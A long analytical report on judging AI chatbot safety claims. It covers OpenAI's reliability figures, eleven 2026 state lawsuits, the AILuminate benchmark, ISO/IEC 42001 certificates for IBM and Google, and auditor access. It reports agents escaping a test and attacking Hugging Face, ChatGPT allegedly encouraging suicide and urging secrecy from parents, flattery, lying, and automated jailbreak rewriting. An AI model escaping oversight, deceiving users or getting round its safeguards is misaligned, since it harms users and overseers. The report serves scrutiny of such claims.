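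In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on its own new set of difficult long conversations, but it didn't say whether that meant 95% of answers or 95% of conversations. If it meant conversations, up to one in 20 still failed. If it meant answers, and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 answers would have only about an 8% chance of containing no failure at 95% reliability, and about a 61% chance at 99%.

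The histories in OpenAI's automated tests contain bad answers from older models, so the tests measure whether a new model can recover from those mistakes. This is useful, since a user may resume an old conversation after an update, but the tests also don't measure whether the new model would make such mistakes itself over a hundred messages.

### Figures for newer models

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. It also reported significant gains on every set of tests that come closer to the problem of long conversations. In these tests, typically no single message reveals that the user may be thinking about self-harm or violence, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also reported improvements for users under 18 in areas including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional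 reliance.

Readers can't use these results to update the 92% figure from October 2025. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. The shift in self-harm scores between October and November 2025 illustrates the problem. A buyer can tell from the results that Astra did at least as well as Sol on the same tests, but not whether failures have fallen by half or by nine-tenths since GPT-5.

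OpenAI ran its main safety tests for Astra on the model without ChatGPT's system-level safeguards. This is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, but OpenAI had criticised the Center for doing something similar.

Outside tests of recent versions are still small. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT understated the urgency in 7 of 150 answers (4.7%), half as often as Gemini and about a third as often as Grok. In the high-risk cases, it did so in 4 of 50 (8%), but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19% (95% interval).

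## The 2026 lawsuits over calling ChatGPT safe

OpenAI has estimated how much ChatGPT's answers to people in distress improved in real use. Nobody outside the company can check that estimate, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over the records behind it. By early December 2026, at least eleven US states had sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety, and the FTC was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

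### The filings from June to November

Florida sued first, naming five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint alleges that they promoted ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged suicide and helped killers plan attacks. Florida's Attorney General also announced that state prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation after reading chat logs.

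Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Texas sued nine days later, and California sued in November.

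| | Filed | Court | Main legal grounds | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Highlands County | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design, fraud, public nuisance | Damages, penalties and an order to stop |
| Eight states | 14 October | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| Texas | 23 October | Collin County | Deceptive practices, children's online safety | Penalties, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert to approve new models |
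| California | 16 November | San Francisco | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties and an order to remove the danger |

All eleven suits were pending in early December, with no known ruling on the merits. The states' claims about OpenAI's conduct therefore remain allegations.

The eleven suits also did not come from eleven independent investigations. Texas accuses OpenAI of promoting a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), and Florida had used the same words in June. Politics may play a part too. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out that when Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued, he was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. The allegations may still be true, but this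 is a reason to wait for the evidence.

The FTC has opened an inquiry, which has not led to an accusation and may never do so. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as part of the inquiry, which began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

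### The statements in dispute

Most of the statements below come from Florida's complaint. The last one comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not what ChatGPT tells its users.

| Statement | Where it appeared | Facts the state sets against it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
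| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | OpenAI's LinkedIn account | The free version doesn't check age. Parental controls work only if a family links its accounts. Researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and self-injury. | Partly testable |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | OpenAI's blog, July 2025 | None about data science | Testable |
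| ChatGPT's research tool "produces cited, structured outputs" | OpenAI's help pages | Courts fined lawyers who relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. | Testable |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, August 2025 | AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. | General praise |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's website | OpenAI put products and revenue ahead of safety, according to a former head of one of its safety teams. | General praise |
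| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing (Florida's paraphrase) | Florida cites no particular advertisement | OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety in one week. | Process |
| OpenAI tests experimental models under strict control and constant oversight (California's paraphrase) | Assurances to users and the public | In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. | Process |

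The claim about data science is the most precise of the seven, and Florida offers no test to refute it. The states have focused on broader statements, which are harder to disprove but matter more to parents.

OpenAI could defend "core to our mission" as puffery, since companies often say such things and nobody can measure a mission. The claim about teenagers is harder to dismiss. A parent will probably read the whole sentence as a promise that a teenager can use ChatGPT safely without anyone changing the settings, even though "helps" is a weak word and a safeguard that prevented one harmful answer in twenty would still help.

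An outsider could test that reading by sending ChatGPT the same few hundred messages about dieting, drugs and self-harm from an account with a 15-year-old's date of birth, from an account with an adult's, and without an account, then comparing the rates of harmful responses. If the teenager's account received far fewer harmful responses than the other two, OpenAI's protections would work for children who give their real age and fail for those who don't. Florida's complaint is mostly about children whose age OpenAI doesn't know, while OpenAI mostly defends how it protects children whose age it knows.

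### How strong the published evidence is

Much of Florida's evidence isn't specific to ChatGPT. The 45% error rate covers several AI assistants, as do the results Florida cites from a study of chatbots' replies to troubled teenagers, in which 90% supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. ChatGPT may have done better or worse than the rest.

The accounts of individual deaths are far more specific, but Florida takes several of them from other people's lawsuits, which no court has decided either. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition also cites suits by parents. Several complaints may therefore describe the same death, which counts as only one case.

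Florida also weakens its case by giving no date for the LinkedIn post about teenagers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died in April 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o, and OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. If OpenAI published the post after introducing the controls, Raine's death is weak evidence that the post was false when it appeared. Tests of the version teenagers were using then would be much better evidence, but Florida cites no failure rate for that version.

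### What the states have to prove

Florida's consumer protection law defines deception much as the FTC does, and it covers omissions as well as statements. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. To collect a civil penalty, the state must show that the violation was wilful, but the law counts a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

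The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts. If it treated each of 100 advertisements as one violation, the limit would be

100 × $10,000 = $1 million

If it counted each of a million Florida users who saw them, the limit would be $10 billion. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

Florida alleges that OpenAI's statements were false. That is harder to prove than a lack of evidence, which was enough for the FTC's bias charge against IntelliVision. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the state might also be able to ask what test results OpenAI had when it told parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe, which is easier to answer than whether ChatGPT is safe.

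The fraud charge is narrower, because it concerns safety for teenagers, and it requires more proof. Florida would normally have to prove that OpenAI knew its statement was false, that the statement mattered to people's decisions, and that people relied on it and suffered harm.

Florida could also win without proving that any statement was false. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. The claims of negligence, defective design and nuisance don't depend on advertising either. A large verdict against OpenAI might therefore leave open whether its statements about safety were deceptive.

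### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", in a statement quoted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). According to Levy, the company says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and the teen version has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies.

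Most of this describes effort, and a buyer can check some of it by looking at the settings. "Industry-leading" is a comparative claim, but OpenAI names no competitor or measure. A tester could settle the claim by running the three-way comparison described above on several companies' chatbots. But if every chatbot did badly, coming first would not show that the protections are adequate.

OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Neither figure says much about the users the states are worried about. A teenager can do homework with ChatGPT and confide in it as well. If 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day on it and 5% spent two hours, the average would be

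0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 120 = 13.6 minutes

OpenAI also replies that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*) and that states should set rules for the whole industry instead of one company. The first reply is true, and a few terrible conversations among more than a billion users cannot show how often ChatGPT fails. But Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

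### What a court can obtain

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before trial, a process called discovery. State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas while still deciding whether to sue.

Discovery has already produced some of the material in Florida's complaint. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business went to trial in spring 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury, including one in which he asked himself what would "take me to $1B". A former board member, Tasha McCauley, told the court of a "toxic culture of lying" at the company. Outsiders could not have uncovered either by prompting ChatGPT. But this evidence concerns motives and management, not how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer.

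Internal test results would be more useful for that purpose. The states could ask for the failure rates that OpenAI left out of its October 2025 announcement about users in distress, the number of conversations those rates were based on, and any tests that gave worse results. They could also ask what OpenAI knew about its protections for teenagers when it advertised them.

Incident records would show what happened in real conversations. Florida repeats an allegation about Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, then did not alert them. A tester can check whether ChatGPT still makes such promises, but only OpenAI's records can show whether its systems flagged Enneking's conversation and whether anyone read it.

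Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing on GPT-4o to one week to launch it a day before Google released a new model, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida relies largely on press reports, some with unnamed sources. Test schedules, emails and minutes from those weeks could confirm or refute this account. Computing records could also settle Florida's allegation that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and delivered 1% to 2%.

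California's attorney general says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that outsiders could not have worked out themselves. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of tests, since 80 incidents in a thousand tests would be far worse than 80 in ten million. The attorney general also doesn't explain what counts as losing control in the opening of the complaint. Before the lawsuit, according to the attorney general, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that California has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to provide more.

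### Why the evidence may stay hidden

Lawsuits are slow, and Mobley's case against Workday, filed in 2023, is still undecided. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a buyer in 2028 or 2029 would learn very little about the product on sale from a verdict on GPT-4o.

Many cases settle before a court decides anything. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media and settled claims from nearly every state. A settlement may make a product safer without establishing whether the company's earlier claims were true. When Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, it did not publish the error rate its investigators believed was correct.

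Judges commonly let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery. The other side's lawyers can read them, but the public usually sees them only if they come up in open court, and sometimes not even then. The FTC can also close its inquiry without publishing what it collected.

Even the documents that come out in the lawsuits are not a fair sample, because each side's lawyers look for the emails that best support their case. Independent evaluators choose their prompts before anyone has seen the answers, so their results are much easier to generalise from.

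Texas wants OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. If a judge agreed, someone outside the company would examine each model before launch instead of years afterwards. This would help other buyers only if the expert could publish the findings.

### Whether liability makes companies publish less

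Florida uses OpenAI's own safety publications against it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida cites this as evidence that the company has known of the danger for years, which could help prove that its violations were wilful. The state also quotes OpenAI's 2025 explanation of why GPT-4o had become too flattering. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that any frank paragraph in a system card may be quoted in a complaint, and advise the company to include fewer such paragraphs.

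But staying silent is legally risky too. Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers, and a company that had concealed such dangers would find that charge harder to defend against. A company may have to hand over private test results in discovery, and not testing is a poor defence when the legal standard is what the company should have known.

These replies don't fully remove the problem, because staff may still put less in writing or avoid studies whose results would look bad to a jury. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra three months after Florida sued, and it included a caution about the limits of the company's tests. That is mild evidence against the fear, though readers can't know what the company chose to leave out.

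How the lawsuits affect what companies publish about safety depends on what the courts punish. Florida's best argument is that OpenAI's advertisements omit risks that its technical reports admit. A company can fix that by toning down its advertisements, without publishing less about safety. If courts instead treated the admission of a risk as proof of recklessness, companies would have a strong reason not to admit risks. Legislators could weaken that incentive by requiring all developers to publish their test results. They could also borrow from a rule in American accident cases. An injured person generally can't use a later repair to prove that the owner was negligent, because allowing this would discourage owners from making repairs.

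## Safety grades and certificates: AILuminate and ISO/IEC 42001

Courts can take years to decide whether a vendor's safety claims were true, and a company choosing a chatbot now can't wait that long. Vendors who sell to businesses therefore point to grades and certificates from third parties. AILuminate is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, that grades a product's answers to dangerous requests. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a certificate under it, such as the one IBM holds for Granite, depends on how the company is run rather than on what the product writes.

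### Who runs AILuminate

MLCommons, the nonprofit behind AILuminate, has the US tax status of a business association. It grew out of a group that measured how fast computers run AI software. Its board includes academics, small companies and large ones. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an open working group that chose the hazards and other design features by consensus. The paper's authors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm. Of the working group's three chairs, one works at Google and two at universities.

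Companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their products included in the first results. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a larger assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft sell models that the benchmark grades, and KPMG advises companies on responsible AI.

### The hazards, the prompts and the grader

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Another five are non-physical: other crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings.

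Three suppliers wrote the prompts for MLCommons. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something dangerous. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Vendors can use the practice set to find faults in their models. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and holds further prompts in reserve to replace any that leak.

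Several language models grade the answers together, and people check a small share of the grades. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their grades. A vendor with a copy of the grader could build it into a product, block every answer that would fail, and earn a perfect score.

Using several graders also makes it less likely that one model's preferences decide the result. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) reports an experiment in which some language models changed the scores they gave when told which model had written an answer. The experiment used only 58 questions and involved dozens of comparisons, so some of those changes may be due to chance.

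### From violations to a grade

A product's score is the percentage of its responses that are harmful by AILuminate's written standard. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons divides that score by a reference score, which is the worse of the two best scores among freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model).

Suppose those two small models give 180 and 240 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts. The reference rate is then 240/12,000, or 2.0%. A vendor's product gives 420 violating answers, so

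score = 420 / 12,000 = 3.5%

ratio = 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75

and the product is graded Fair. The table shows how many violations would earn each grade with this invented reference.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
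| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

In June 2026 MLCommons still listed these thresholds under version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, but another of its pages, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, uses the label v1.1. A vendor that cites a grade should therefore give both the version and the date.

Because the grades are relative, a product's grade can change even if the product stays the same. If next year's best small models halved their violation rate to 1.0%, the same 420 violations would be 3.5 times the reference, and the product would drop from Fair to Poor. Relative grading also guarantees that at least two small models earn Good or better. If every product on the market gave harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts, a typical product would still be graded Good.

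Chance has little effect on the overall grade, because with 12,000 answers the margin of error on the 3.5% figure is only about a third of a percentage point. It has more effect on the grades for single hazards. With 1,000 prompts, a product with a true violation rate of 2% could easily give anywhere from 12 to 28 violating answers, a range nearly as wide as the Good band.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader's mistakes the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. These errors cancel out only in part, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that they largely do because the same grader scores the reference models. Suppose the grader misses 10% of violating answers and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. A reference system with a true rate of 1% would then score 1.89%, and a product with a true rate of 3%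 would score 3.67%. The measured ratio is 1.9, so the product would be graded Fair, although its true ratio of 3 corresponds to Poor. The same error rates would lower a product with a true rate of 0.3% from Very Good to Good. False alarms push every ratio towards 1 and therefore every grade towards Good. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, no product can be graded Excellent, because even a perfect one would score 1%.

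### Grades for named products

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English-language grades for 15 systems.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with moderation, Mistral Large with moderation |
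| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

The Mistral results are the most useful to a buyer. Both Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when a filter checked their answers, so a business that installs either model without the filter shouldn't rely on the better grade. MLCommons included OLMo, from a nonprofit developer, as a control because it was older and had less safety training. Its Poor grade shows that a model can do badly on the test.

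All 15 systems date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the grades provide almost no information about what those companies sell today.

The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for testing but have no published result. Their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. A vendor that expects a bad grade can avoid publication this way, so a missing grade is a reason for buyers to ask questions. NVIDIA's absence is notable because the AILuminate paper's first author works there.

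The grades do not obviously favour the companies that helped build the test. Three of the paper's authors work for Meta, yet both of its models received Good, while both models from Anthropic, which has no employees among the authors, received Very Good. Industry involvement probably matters more in decisions that help every vendor, such as letting companies opt out and grading products against one another instead of against a fixed level of harm.

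### What a good grade leaves out

MLCommons acknowledges that the test has only "negative predictive power", which means that a bad result reveals a problem, but a good one shows only that the test found no critical weakness. The prompts are artificial, and because each conversation is a single question and answer, the benchmark can't detect failures that build up over a long conversation.

AILuminate also does not yet test for bias, so a buyer cannot use its grade to check whether a model treats people unequally. The hate category covers answers that demean people for personal characteristics such as race, but a model could pass it and still score the same CV lower under a woman's name. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work on a bias test that uses pairs of prompts differing only in gender.

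The benchmark also doesn't check whether advice is correct. In the category for medical, legal, financial and election advice, an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer. An answer that recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug and then told the user to consult a doctor would pass. Refusals pass in every category, and AILuminate doesn't measure how often a product refuses harmless requests, so a product that refused everything would be graded Excellent.

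The main test also excludes skilled attackers. PRISM Eval, a company that worked on the benchmark, built a tool that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model complies. In an early trial, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons has since published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly every system's score fell under these attacks, some by a full grade or more. But as with its other benchmarks still in development, MLCommons replaced the models' names with numbers, so buyers can't use the results to choose between products.

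### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor inspects

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Private firms, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those firms.

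KPMG (2026) describes an audit plan in which the auditor first reads the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The auditor returns for shorter surveillance audits in the second and third years and a full audit in the fourth. A vendor may release several new models between audits.

An auditor might ask who is responsible for testing a model for bias, where the company records the results, and who decides how to respond to a bad result. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum result. Suppose one vendor's model gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of dangerous prompts and another's to 10%. If both companies measured the rate, recorded it, had the right manager review it and followed their own plan for reducing it, both could earn the certificate.

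MLCommons also says the standard lacks the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. It has an interest in saying so, because its new programme would supply those measurements. It is helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice, and wants the guide to give benchmarks a role.

A certificate still has some value. A company that has put someone in charge of complaints and keeps records of its tests will probably find and fix a fault sooner than one that hasn't. Those records also give a large customer or a regulator something specific to ask for. But a certificate is evidence of how a company manages its work, and a vendor that uses it to support a claim about fair or safe answers is overstating what it shows.

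### What IBM's marks for Granite measure

IBM cites several outside assessments of Granite, its family of open models. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* calls the ISO certificate "an AI auditor's seal-of-approval" and cites it alongside a record transparency score. The table also includes two independent tests, one of a filter IBM sells with Granite and one of Granite's own answers.

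| Mark | What it measures | IBM's result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How IBM manages the Granite language models | Certified |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | What IBM disclosed about Granite 3.3 | 95 out of 100 |
| GuardBench | How well filters detect harmful text | Six of the top ten places |
| HELM Safety | How Granite 4.0 Small answers public safety tests | Lower half of the 2025 models |

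The audit firm Schellman carried out IBM's ISO audit. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit took less than three months and found "zero non-conformities", meaning no departures from the standard. Le Hors and Leist report in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework* that it found "zero major non-conformities", which would allow for minor ones. Leist co-wrote both, so the difference may be careless wording, but a buyer could ask IBM for the auditor's findings.

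IBM and TechRepublic soon presented the certificate as a property of the models. When IBM launched Granite 4.0, it described an audit of its "AI development process" and, in the same sentence, called Granite the only open model family to achieve certification. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then stated that "Granite 4.0 models are ISO 42001 certified", which invites the same misreading as IBM's own product page.

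The score is impressive as a measure of transparency. Stanford HAI puts the average at 40, the runner-up, Writer, at 72, and xAI at 14. But the index awards points for disclosing facts, whatever those facts are. One item covers the instructions a developer gives to the people who write its training data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the item-by-item scoring from the university's centre for research on large models, gives IBM the point for explaining that it had acquired no new data of that kind. This is fair for an index of openness, but it means a developer could also gain points by publishing a terrible safety result.

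A high score does mean outsiders have more information for checking a claim. It also makes it harder to excuse IBM's failure to name the "similar models" it says Granite outperforms on safety.

### What outside tests of Granite found

The best independent evidence about Granite's answers comes from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines five public tests. They cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In Stanford HAI's chart of the results, Granite 4.0 Small ranks ahead of Mistral Small 3, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, but behind the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

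This supports IBM's claim somewhat if "similar models" means open models of moderate size, but not if it means the market leaders. But the differences are small. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI suspects that the tests can no longer separate the best ones. IBM has since released newer versions of Granite. MLCommons' English and French lists of named grades don't include any Granite models.

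GuardBench, from researchers at the European Commission, is also independent, but it tests safety filters. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, it uses 40 datasets to measure how well they flag harmful prompts and answers. IBM's filter, Granite Guardian, did very well, but that result doesn't benefit a customer who runs Granite without Guardian.

IBM's most striking safety figure also depends on the filter. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* reports that jailbreaks succeed only 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a public test, when Guardian is paired with a Granite model. To its credit, IBM names both the test and the setup, and it has invited outside hackers to look for weaknesses. Before relying on the figure, a buyer would want to know how often Granite fails without the filter and how many harmless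 requests the filter blocks.

### The same certificate at Google Cloud

Google Cloud announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in December 2024. Manfra (2024), the company's head of risk and compliance, wrote that the certificate was for "our AI management system" and helped demonstrate Google's commitment. That wording is accurate and harder to misread than "ISO certified" beside the name of a model. But Manfra opened by listing bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and security as concerns about AI systems, so a reader might conclude that the auditor had measured all five.

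Buyers also can't use the two certificates to compare the companies, because IBM's covers the management of one family of language models and Google's covers the management system of a cloud business. KPMG, explaining its Canadian firm's certificate, says an auditor confirms that a system works "within its defined scope". The company being certified proposes that scope, so a buyer should ask to see it.

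Other certificates do involve testing a product. In August 2026, KPMG announced that one of its AI tools had earned AIUC-1, a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, after more than 900 technical tests. These covered areas including hallucinations, unsafe content and attempts to hijack the tool with hidden instructions. This is closer to what most buyers imagine by "certified", but the number of tests doesn't show how well the tool did on them.

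### Training for the test

Developers can train their models to raise any published score. At IBM, a team led by Nathalie Baracaldo runs Granite through the latest safety benchmarks, looks for weak spots, and generates training data to fix them. This is sensible engineering, and users benefit if the model also becomes safer on questions outside the benchmarks. But the next score on the same benchmark is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have improved mainly on the kinds of question the benchmark contains.

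Hidden prompts are a good defence against memorisation. If a product gave violating answers to 0.5% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones, the 1.5-point gap would far exceed the margin of error of about 0.3 points, giving MLCommons good reason to suspect that the vendor had trained on the practice set.

The secret prompts are a weaker defence against subtler tuning. They come from the same pool as the practice prompts, and suppliers could write several variants of one original prompt. Tuning a model on the practice set should therefore help it on the secret set, even if real users ask quite different things. MLCommons plans to sell vendors practice testing "to guide iterative model tuning", which will make such tuning more common. When MLCommons tests a model through the vendor's own API, it also has to send the vendor the secret prompts.

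MLCommons therefore sets rules for vendors in addition to keeping some information secret. A vendor may not study the hazard categories and train its product to refuse those topics. If it advertises a grade, the product on sale must have the same model, system prompt and filters as the one tested, and the vendor must name the benchmark's version. MLCommons can publicly correct a vendor that breaks the rules, or ban it permanently, but it relies partly on vendors' own declarations to detect violations.

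Another objection is that safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A more capable model better understands what a question is really asking and what the tester wants, so safety scores may rise with each generation even if the developer has done no new safety work. The vendor can then advertise gains in general ability as gains in safety. On HELM Safety, models from 2023 score lower than later ones, which is consistent with this objection, but better safety training would produce the same trend.

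AILuminate's grades follow general ability less closely. Gemma 2 9B, a small free model, did better than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the latter about 45 times its size. Low ability can also make a model look safe. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the dangerous request. A tester can check whether high or low ability is inflating safety scores by comparing them with general ability scores across many models. If the two rankings are almost the same, the safety score adds very little information.

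The case for AILuminate is that vendors' own tests have most of these weaknesses and more. A vendor that tests itself picks the prompts, the grader and the rivals, and can change all three before the next launch. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how far users can rely on 26 benchmarks. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead people and gave each a severity between 0 and 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions. Letting developers run a test as often as they like, for example, has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which the researchers judged to make the problem 70% less likely, so it earns

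0.8 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.56 points

AILuminate came first with an average of 74 out of 100, and the runner-up averaged 61. Its lead was largest on how well a benchmark stays useful over time, where it scored 75 and all but one of the others scored 28 or less. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public bias test that Anthropic still uses, scored 0 on this measure. AILuminate's lowest score was 51, for how fully it covers its subject.

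These scores warrant some caution. Several of the researchers, including McGregor, also worked on AILuminate. The severities are expert guesses, and when five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.53). The ranking also rewards secrecy, which means outsiders can't examine the official prompts or the grader and have to trust an organisation whose backers sell some of the products it grades.

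Even so, a buyer comparing two chatbots would learn more from recent AILuminate grades for both than from each vendor's own safety figures, because AILuminate tests both products with the same questions under the same rules. But such grades are hard to find for models still on sale.

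## What an outside tester needs: access, data and computing power

Recent AILuminate grades are hard to find, so anyone who wants to know how a current model behaves may have to test it themselves. Much of the debate about outside tests is over how much access testers should have to a model's internals. Vendors resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets and users' private data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much that access helps an auditor, and whether more queries or more computing power can replace it.

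### Three simulated audits

In each audit, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained to answer one question about a model. They varied the number of queries the probe could learn from, its size (which represented the auditor's computing power), and its access to the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the numerical score behind that output, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that turn an input into an output.

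| | Fairness gap | False reports | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Does the reported answer belong to this query or to another one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
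| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

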